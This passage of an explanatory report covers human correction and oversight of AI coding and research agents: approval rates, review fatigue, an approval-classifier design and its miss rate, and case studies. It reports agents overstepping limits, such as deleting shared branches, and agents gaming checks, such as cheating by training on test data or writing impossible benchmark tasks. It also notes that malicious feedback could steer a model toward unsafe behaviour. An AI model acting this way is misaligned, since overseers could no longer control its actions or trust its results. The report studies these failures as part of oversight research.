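Suppose the model wrote that it would load more pictures when the visitor scrolls, and the user replied "I meant numbered pages". The word "scrolls" might have a probability of 60% without the reply and 6% with it (these numbers are invented). Its score is then log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, and training makes the model less likely to write it in similar situations. The word "pictures" would be about as likely either way, so its score would be close to zero and training would barely change its probability. If the user changes the subject instead, all the scores tend to be near zero and training has almost no effect.

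Kleine Buening and colleagues trained small open models on 14,000 real chatbot conversations that another team had selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B's score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its score on hard prompts, mainly mathematics and coding, rose from 14.0% to 15.5%. With randomly chosen conversations, the instruction-following score still rose slightly, to 84.5%, but the hard-prompt score fell to 13.4%. The smaller Qwen3-4B got worse at the hard prompts even with the selected conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes a related approach that uses the user's follow-up message to rewrite the unsatisfactory answer.

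An agent can also store corrections in memory without retraining. *TellOnce* (2026) tests this with a simulated user, which it compares with the judgements of five researchers. The simulated user recognised 95% of the occasions that called for a correction, but its feedback expressed the right preference only 67% of the time. An agent that stores such feedback could therefore learn the wrong preference.

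Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that people could use repeated feedback to push a model towards unsafe behaviour, because the method can't distinguish malicious corrections from helpful ones. Honest corrections can also cause problems when they apply to only one task. If a developer writes "on second thought, skip the tests" for a reason specific to that task, a coding agent trained on the message might start skipping tests for everyone.

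The method also learns nothing when a developer fixes the agent's code by hand without sending a follow-up message. SWE-chat records those edits, so a future method could use them, but it would have to infer the reason for each one.

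## Records of approvals and code review

Records of approvals and code reviews cover far more decisions than any experiment, including decisions to accept work. But they rarely show whether the accepted work was good, so they are only indirect evidence of how many problems people catch in routine checks.

### What a 93% acceptance rate can mean

Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users could reach this rate by clicking without reading, or by reading carefully when nearly every prompt deserves approval. In the invented examples below, three users each see 1,000 prompts and accept 930 of them.

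| | Unwanted actions proposed | Unwanted actions refused | Wanted actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user, mediocre agent | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Careless user, poor agent | 350 | 70 | 0 |
| Average user, good agent | 10 | 5 | 65 |

The detection rates are 100%, 20% and 50%. To tell these users apart, we'd need to know how many of the proposed actions were unwanted, for example by planting some known bad ones. Also, not every refusal is a correction. Someone may refuse a test run because they would rather run the tests themselves.

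The same problem affects pull requests, the finished changes that a developer or agent submits for review before they become part of the shared code. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports that projects merged 91.5% of the pull requests from Claude Code and 43.3% of those from Google's Jules. But it warns that a high merge rate doesn't mean a person approved the changes, because some agents merge their own work.

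### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts, most of them harmless. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. The two have different remedies. Showing fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but someone who trusts the agent too much can approve even the first prompt of the day without scrutiny.

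Wu and colleagues cite research, mostly from outside software development, in which people paid less attention to warnings as they saw more of them, and monitored automation less closely when they were busy with other tasks. In their survey, 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. This was least common for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and most common for using the internet or outside services (36%). People seem to pay somewhat more attention to riskier actions.

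Many of these approvals were probably harmless. Worryingly, though, the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving this way more often than other respondents for six of the seven types of action.

People who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without a close look, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards, such as restricting what the agent could access. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so many would have trouble finding out later that they had approved something harmful.

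Respondents who read diffs were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings, without looking closely. They may just be more cautious in general.

### How many faults reviewers find

A search found no study that measured what share of faults professional reviewers find in AI-written code during their normal work. The best direct measurement comes from the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants fixed 39% of the silent faults in short Python tasks. However, those participants were checking code they had just requested. A colleague who reviews a pull request has the advantage of not having worked on the change, but usually knows less about its purpose.

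*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers working with AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The AI reviews redirected the experts' attention, presumably towards whatever the AI mentioned. AI-written reviews could therefore introduce automation bias into a check meant to protect against it.

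AI reviewers also have trouble with code that looks reasonable but breaks a rule of the field it serves. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested this with five short Python functions, each with one planted fault. One function marked an aircraft as due for maintenance only when it had reached its limits for both flying hours and flight cycles, though either one should have been enough. Another calculated insurance premiums with a fixed 365-day year, where the convention was to use the actual number of days. The AI reviewer found the fault between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the function.

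Five functions are too few to give a general rate, and the test didn't include human reviewers. But nothing in the maintenance function shows that "and" should be "or". An aircraft engineer might notice at once, while an excellent programmer who had never worked in aviation probably wouldn't. Detection rates therefore depend on how well the reviewer knows the subject the fault involves, so a figure such as 39% can't be applied from one team to another.

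Some faults get through because nobody runs the checks. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) found that peripheral developers, who contribute to a project less often, were more likely than core developers to merge agents' pull requests without running the automated checks. This is much easier to fix than inattention, because maintainers can block merges until the checks pass.

### A classifier in place of the prompt

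Anthropic's auto mode is meant to reduce approval fatigue by having a classifier (here, a language model that allows or blocks actions) handle most approvals. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, because the developer can review and undo them later. The classifier checks the rest, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

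The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, and decides whether the user authorised what the agent is about to do. A fast first stage either allows or blocks the action, and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a slower second stage reasons about the action and can reverse that decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a person has to step in.

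Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. On a separate set of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, the full system missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In a typical case, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project) and the agent starts deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

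In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier designed to stop dangerous actions had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the history of a shared branch.

Most of the classifier's blocks are probably false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10 of every 10,000 actions overreach. The classifier would stop about eight of them and block about 40 ordinary actions, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. People who saw that many false alarms might soon stop reading them, but the agent usually just tries another way, which takes little of anyone's attention.

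A person would have to stop at least 44 of the same 52 actions to beat the classifier. Nobody has published that comparison, and this set would favour people, since some of the actions were included because an employee refused them. The set also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, which experienced users do more often, but arguably a step backwards for those who read each prompt carefully. It advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with the classifier. The classifier also doesn't judge the quality of the work, unlike the automated reviewers that raise agents' benchmark scores.

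### More code for the same reviewers

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) looked for signs of complacency among 669 developers in 103 projects that had started receiving pull requests from agents. After the agents arrived, these developers' reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. We would expect this if people were getting careless, but the study went beyond a simple before-and-after comparison.

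But Awan also followed 228 developers in projects without agent activity, and their reviews changed in much the same way. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the group of interest. Suppose the average review fell from 10 comments to 7 in projects with agents and from 10 to 7.5 in projects without. A before-and-after comparison would blame the agents for three lost comments, but only half a comment would be specific to the projects that had them. (These numbers are invented.)

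Pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer, which was the clearest change specific to the projects with agents. Testing also improved somewhat. Awan concludes that the decline in thoroughness reflects wider changes in software development. But developers in the control projects may have been using AI privately, so AI could be one of those changes. A short review can also mean there was little to criticise, so these records don't show whether reviewers missed more faults.

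Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks the activity of engineering teams. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so they compared changes at firms that had just adopted the agents with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them or never did.

| After a firm adopted coding agents | Estimated change |
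|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +30% |
| Commits | +20% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Issues resolved | No significant change |

An issue here is a piece of planned work, such as a feature or a repair, and counts as resolved once the code is in use. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12% in resolved issues. Chen and Stratton found no sign that issues had become bigger, which would have hidden a real gain. They checked this by using a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer.

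The paper attributes the gap to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the paper, reports that the number of changes requested per pull request nearly doubled.

Suppose reviewers used to send back half of all pull requests one time each, and now send back all of them one time each. The average pull request then needs two readings instead of 1.5, so with 23% more pull requests, reviewers have to do 64% more readings. The starting rate is invented, but at any similar rate, reviewers' work would grow by much more than 23%.

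Reviewers at these firms, then, did not approve code automatically, and they objected more after agents arrived. In Awan's projects, reviewers objected less, with or without agents. Both results can be right, because Awan followed individual developers while Chen and Stratton compared whole firms. Requests for changes don't measure the detection rate, though. If agents' drafts contain twice as many faults, reviewers will object twice as often even if they are no better at finding them.

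Pipeline Mag points out that the average pull request did not get bigger, which suggests that the drafts were worse rather than harder to read. If so, correcting the agent before it submits a pull request should help more than adding reviewers. But some firms tightened their approval rules after outages, which could explain part of the rise in requested changes. Approval rules can also be the bottleneck. A junior engineer interviewed for the paper worked on a project where changes could be approved only by one senior colleague, who looked at the junior engineer's work about once a week.

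These figures come from the August 2026 version of the paper. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that Chen and Stratton released a revision in November with 655 firms and data up to August. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, an independent study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, also found that gains shrink between writing code and releasing it. Three generations of AI tools together raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%.

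Engineers and engineering leaders reported a similar strain on code review in a survey of 377 people by LeadDev, a publisher for software teams. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and has an interest in the finding that people can't keep up. Review capacity was named as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software by 45% of respondents (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*). While 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, 58% said they understood the intent of the code without understanding every detail.

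People's impressions of pull request growth may be unreliable. In the survey, 67% said that pull requests had grown, but the Jellyfish data apparently show no growth. Few organisations keep the records needed to measure how well their reviews work. Only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracked the defects that reached production, and without that number it cannot calculate what share of defects its reviewers caught.

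### The case for checking only what cannot be undone

If people can't check everything well, they could check fewer things. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) argues that developers should write loops instead of directing agents step by step. A loop is a reusable set of instructions that gives the agent a goal, a way to check its own results and a rule for when to stop. In one example, the agent keeps adding tests until a program shows that they cover all the code or two rounds pass without progress. People approve only the steps that can't be undone.

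The argument for reviewing only irreversible actions is that developers have limited attention. Suppose a developer has 20 minutes a day for approvals, and the agent takes 400 actions, four of which can't be undone. The developer has three seconds per action if they review all 400, but five minutes per action if they review only those four. Mistakes in the other 396 still happen, but tests may reveal them, and the developer can reverse them. In terms of the imitation-learning bound, this policy has people check the actions where one mistake does the most damage.

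Macedo also examined 50 published loops. Human approval appears in 36% of them, mostly before actions that are destructive, affect a live system, spend money or reach people outside the project. Most of the loops (70%) rely mainly on an automatic test or a fixed rule to judge whether the work is finished, and only one relies mainly on a person.

This shows how some designers divide the work between people and programs, but not whether the division gives good results. Macedo didn't run the loops, took all of them from one catalogue, and classified them without a second opinion. The paper also cites an experiment, apparently the one by He and colleagues, in which people trusted plausible plans too readily, which is a reason to doubt routine checks. But people who checked individual actions in that experiment did no better on average, so it doesn't show that people would check irreversible steps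 well.

Someone also has to recognise which steps are irreversible. Anthropic's list of reasons for dangerous actions includes honest mistakes, such as an agent assuming that a shared resource is safe to use in tests. If the agent decides when to ask for approval, it won't ask in such a case. A fixed rule, such as requiring approval for every command that affects a live database, is safer but covers only the dangers somebody thought of. Human reviewers have a similar problem, since 68% of the LeadDev respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look.

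CodeRabbit applies a version of this policy to its own code. According to its chief executive, Harjot Gill, most low-risk changes ship without human review. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose the freedom to skip review until their record improves. Gill would send changes to payments, access rules or database structure to an engineer who owns that area. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, so it can notice when the policy is failing. Kerner's article gives no figures on how well the policy works.

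### Faults of intent in reversible steps

Checking only irreversible steps catches most misunderstandings late, because they happen in reversible steps. An agent that builds infinite scroll instead of numbered pages only edits files, and the developer can undo every edit. In auto mode, those edits don't reach the classifier. A developer who checks only irreversible steps would first see the feature when it was about to go live, so for catching misunderstandings, this amounts to one final check.

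Such a policy would leave out most of the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues found in real sessions. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In five of those, the damage was outside the project. Most of the 11 involved an agent doing something it had no permission to do, so approval prompts suit them well.

Rare, serious breakdowns can matter more than common, minor ones. If an ordinary breakdown wastes ten minutes, the 11 serious ones would outweigh all the others only if each wasted more than 240 hours, or about six working weeks. Losing a company's production database could easily waste that much time, while publishing a release too early usually wouldn't. The count of 11 may also be low because approval prompts were already stopping some dangerous actions. These figures therefore support keeping the checks on irreversible steps but don't justify dropping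 the rest.

Macedo's position is less extreme than the paper's title. Macedo advises against using a loop when success is a matter of taste or when a new project has no clear direction yet. In those cases, a person is most likely to need to correct the agent's idea of what they want. The pagination request is harder to classify. It sounds well defined, so a developer could reasonably put it in a loop with a test that checks whether more pictures appear, and the agent would pass.

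More approval prompts wouldn't solve this, because each edit looks harmless on its own. One or two checks per feature, made where the choice is visible, would take far less attention than approving every edit.

Steps can also become harder to undo as the project goes on. If an agent stores dates without time zones, a developer can easily change that on the first day. After a month of real orders, the developer can still restore the old code in seconds, but nobody can recover the missing time zones unless another record contains them. A team that reserves its attention for irreversible steps would have to include edits that set the format of stored data, even though they look as harmless as any others.

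## Case reports from machine learning, chip design and 3D modelling

Outside ordinary software, much of what we know about course correction comes from teams describing a single project of their own. Without a comparison group, such a case can show that a way of correcting an agent can work, and sometimes exactly how a fault got past the person checking, but not how much worse the result would have been without the corrections. One case below is more informative because the researchers split a run partway through and gave human guidance to only one of the two continuations.

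### Steering a run without stopping it

*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that improves a ranking model that chooses which searches to suggest when someone taps an empty search bar. The agent proposes a change to the model, writes the code, trains a new version and tests how well it predicts recorded user behaviour. If the predictions improve enough, the agent keeps the change. In the main campaign, the agent tested 1,097 changes in 31 days, trying about seven at a time. A typical training run took three and a half hours.

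Instead of approving these changes one by one, engineers put their corrections in material that the agent read at the start of each round. The agent never had to wait for them, but a correction couldn't affect the round already in progress. One round used roughly 2,000 hours of AI chip time, so a correction that just missed the start of a round could waste a lot of computing, but little of the engineers' time.

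When progress stalled, engineers suggested ideas, such as processing content with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The paper lists a transformer of this kind among the successful structural changes, but the list doesn't show how much it contributed on its own. The agent also found improvements that the team had never tried.

Engineers also corrected the agent during an earlier campaign, when it tested one change at a time. It had failed eight times in a row to improve the model by tuning the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Each attempt took six to ten hours, so the eight failures had taken two or three days. Engineers added them to a list headed "What Didn't Work" and directed the agent to the model's architecture instead.

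Eight failures in a row were, on their own, weak evidence that optimiser tuning was a dead end. On one of the two models in the earlier campaigns, the agent kept only 15.6% of its changes, and at that rate a streak of eight failures would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. But the engineers could also see how badly the attempts had failed. One optimiser change increased the prediction error by 6.2%.

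The correction with the widest effect changed the agent's objective. At first, the agent tried to improve a measure of how well the model predicted clicks. This measure gave too much credit for trivial predictions, where the person's destination was obvious, so a better score didn't reliably mean a better service.

The engineers replaced the measure with a weighted error, where lower is better:

0.3 × error in predicting clicks + 0.7 × error in predicting what people do afterwards

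The agent now had to reduce this total by at least 0.0005 to keep a change. A change that reduces the click error by 0.001 and has no other effect lowers the total by 0.0003, so the agent discards it. The same reduction in the second error lowers the total by 0.0007, so the agent keeps the change. By correcting the objective once, the engineers changed how the agent judged every later attempt without having to inspect any of them.

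They also shortened the warm-up phase of training, in which a model's adjustments gradually get larger, from 300,000 steps to 200,000 so that new versions would remain suitable for release. Giving the agent its full history of experiments had left about a third of its edits malformed, so they gave it a shorter, structured summary instead and set stricter rules for its output. The share of malformed edits fell to 0.8%.

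The final model increased searches by 0.23% (plus or minus 0.15 percentage points) in a test with real users. It also made suggestions appear more slowly. The agent's objective didn't include speed, so people had to weigh the delay. The test compared the new model with the old one, so it measured what the engineers and the agent achieved together, not how the agent would have done without their corrections.

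The share of changes that the agent kept rose from 15.6% in the earlier campaign to 29.6% in the main one, but Li, Liang and Raj caution that this wasn't a controlled comparison. The share may also be a poor measure of progress. The researchers based the 0.0005 threshold for keeping a change on the average difference between past runs that measured random variation in training. If the threshold equals that average and the variation follows a normal curve, a change with no effect would pass about one time in five.

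### One run with and without human guidance

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, had an agent create benchmarks for other research agents. It wrote ten tasks, tested several models on them, and revised them over ten rounds. The aim was to make the tasks hard enough that the models scored low, but an agent can easily get low scores by writing impossible tasks. Five AI judges therefore checked whether each version was correct, feasible and useful, among other things. If a version failed any check, the agent normally couldn't build on it.

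A person could also step in between rounds. After a round, the system paused and prepared a review packet with the scores for each task, the points the models had missed, the judges' verdicts, counts of the actions and tools used, and links to the full records. The person then wrote instructions, which the agent could read in the next round along with its earlier work. No model ran while the system waited, so unlike at Meta's search team, each review delayed the agent, but it couldn't continue in the wrong direction while the person was thinking.

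The most useful comparison involved a benchmark about faults that degrade an AI model's training without producing an error message. After five rounds, Muse Spark 1.1, which was also writing the tasks, still scored above 92 out of 100. The researchers then split the run into two branches. The agent continued without human guidance in one, while in the other a person told it to give the models a job lasting several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade a repair by testing how the program behaved.

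| Model attempting the tasks | Score without guidance | Score with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1 | 64.2 |
| Muse Glimmer | 85.6 | 54.2 |
| Nemotron | 83.8 | 48.8 |

Both continuations had the same first five rounds, source material and AI judges, so the difference between them is a fairly direct estimate of what the person added to the AI feedback. The new tasks were hard for the models the agent had been trying to defeat, and also for Nemotron, whose scores the agent didn't use in its revisions.

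The result comes from only one split, and chance could explain some of the gap. Muse Spark also served as all five judges, so it may have missed flaws in the tasks it had written. The person's instructions were specific, much like the plans that fixed failed coding attempts in PAUSE, so the result doesn't show that a vague objection would have helped.

Specific guidance at the start also worked better, producing benchmarks that were harder for Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the revisions. On a benchmark about replies to peer reviewers, Opus 5 scored 83.1 when the instructions were a single sentence and 65.9 when they were a detailed specification with selected sources. The gap was smaller on a benchmark about research ideas that had already failed (90.7 against 84.4). Without any human input, the agent produced a benchmark on which Opus 5 scored 98.0, but that result is harder to compare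 because the agent also chose its own topic.

Li, Jin and colleagues didn't run the system without AI judges, so we can't say how much the judges improved the benchmarks. The judges did find faults that the scores couldn't show. In one case, answers had leaked into files that the models could read. In another, the agent cited a book chapter but had saved only a university's home page. In one run, the judges also rejected the version with the lowest score so far because it wasn't feasible. The agent went back to an earlier version and later reached an even lower score with tasks that passed every check.

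### Whether models can take over the judgement

The AI judges were better at rejecting bad work than at getting the stalled run moving again. A model that replaced the person would have to do both and also detect when an agent was gaming its objective.

Li, Jin and colleagues tested this last ability with 169 records of research agents. Each record contained cheating, such as training a model on the data meant for testing it. The typical record had 264 commands, only one of which was part of the cheating. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found an average of 73% of the cheating commands, and about 70% of its flags were correct. However, most of the cheating was planted. The test also had no honest records, so it couldn't measure how often the monitor would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong.

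Choosing a research direction seems even harder. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then scored the proposals again. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and almost all the models were within the range expected from guessing.

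Baig and colleagues estimate that people would agree on 77% of the proposal pairs. For each proposal, they took a score from a randomly chosen researcher who had been in a different discussion pair, then checked which proposal scored higher. The two scores could therefore come from different people, neither of whom had compared the proposals. Agreement was 83% for the 50 proposal pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

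Fable 5 agreed with the researchers more often when the two proposals addressed different research questions, doing so on 69% of 74 such pairs. If those 74 pairs are part of the 92, it agreed on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals addressed the same question. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but engineers face the same kind of choice when an agent is stuck and could try several things next.

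The researchers' judgements are an uncertain standard. Estimated agreement between them was only 53% before the discussions, when judgements were included regardless of confidence. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Being good at other work therefore doesn't seem to be enough to do well on this test. Each score had a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

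*IdeaTaste* (2026) provides similar evidence from other fields of research. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature up to 2025, which were then compared with papers published in 2026. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals lower than the human papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. The comparison probably favours people, because their ideas had already survived long enough to become papers.

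Models may need less help once someone has chosen the problem. At Meta, the agent designed and ran most of the experiments, while engineers set the objective and intervened when the search got stuck. This fits the session logs, where people who understood the task recovered from trouble more often. But the evidence that people choose a direction better than models comes from small tests, and the advantage may not last.

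### Feedback from chip simulators

Chip designers need less human judgement for some checks because they can simulate a circuit before manufacture. They describe the circuit in a language such as Verilog, and software reports errors in the description or in the simulated circuit's behaviour.

In *Chip-Chat*, Blocklove, Garg and colleagues (2023) had a hardware engineer and GPT-4 design a small 8-bit processor through conversation, then sent the design for manufacture. They also tested several chatbots on simpler circuits. If a circuit failed, the chatbot first received the error messages from the design tools. A person gave increasingly detailed help only when those messages weren't enough. GPT-4 completed most of the circuits, usually with the tools' feedback alone.

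People helped only with the problems that remained unsolved after the simulator's feedback, so these results don't show that simulator feedback is better than human feedback. A fair comparison would test both on the same failed circuits. The models are also long obsolete, so the exact success rates no longer matter much.

Simulating a circuit before asking an engineer to review it is a sensible way to save the engineer's time, as long as someone checks what the simulation tests. In *Chip-Chat*, the chatbot wrote the tests as well as the circuits, so a circuit built on a misread specification could pass. An engineer can't edit the circuit of a finished chip, so the last check before manufacture deserves much more attention than any single round of simulation.

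### Feedback from a picture

A person can notice every failure and still be unable to give a useful correction. In *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) had an agent write programs for Blender, a 3D modelling tool. Each program had to place two or three trees and one or two cars around a house. A person who saw the finished picture but not the code told the agent what was wrong. A scene succeeded if it was complete, the objects had plausible sizes and stood on the ground, and nothing overlapped.

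Three groups of ten runs used increasingly detailed instructions, but none of the 30 runs produced a successful scene. Many met the other requirements, but all failed the one about overlaps.

The clearest example took three runs. In the first, the program checked whether each new object would collide with anything already in the scene, including the ground. Every object has to touch the ground, so the program rejected every position and ran out of time before placing the trees and cars. The person could see only that the trees and cars were missing, and reported that.

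The agent then rewrote the program but left the house out of the collision check. The trees and cars appeared, but objects now overlapped. When the person pointed this out, the agent put everything back into the check, including the ground, and the program ran out of time again.

Both of the person's comments were accurate, but neither identified the cause. In the chain model, a person who catches every fault eventually gets a sound result, because each new attempt has a fresh chance of success. In this case, however, the agent kept replacing one fault with the other.

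Wang and Wang then added one fact about the code to the instructions, telling the agent to leave the ground out of the collision check. In three separate tests, the agent succeeded within three cycles of runs and feedback. This suggests that it could write the program once it was told what to change.

But the added fact was the solution, and someone had to find it first. The comparison was also uneven, because the earlier groups had only two cycles. The most detailed instructions required the agent to check for collisions with all objects in the scene, so its fault came partly from following them literally. The study involved one reviewer, one type of scene and one family of models, so its 0% success rate may not apply elsewhere.

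A reviewer may not need to read the code to avoid this problem. Wang and Wang suggest showing signals from inside the program, such as timeouts and repeated collisions. A message like "no position found for the car: collides with ground" would have let the person give the right correction immediately. Wang and Wang also think that simple feedback on the result may be enough when a visible failure has one fairly direct cause. That could explain why agents in Mehta's test fixed every broken container when given only the symptom.

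A picture can also hide faults in mechanical design. An agent drawing a plate with a hole in the middle could fix the hole 50 millimetres from the left edge or tie it to the centre of the plate. The two drawings look identical, but if an engineer later makes the plate wider, only the second hole stays in the middle. A list of the drawing's dimensions and rules would show the difference before anyone changed the plate. This example is based on how design software works, not on an experiment. The Blender study didn't test anything like a working part, which a reviewer would also need to check for whether it could carry its load.
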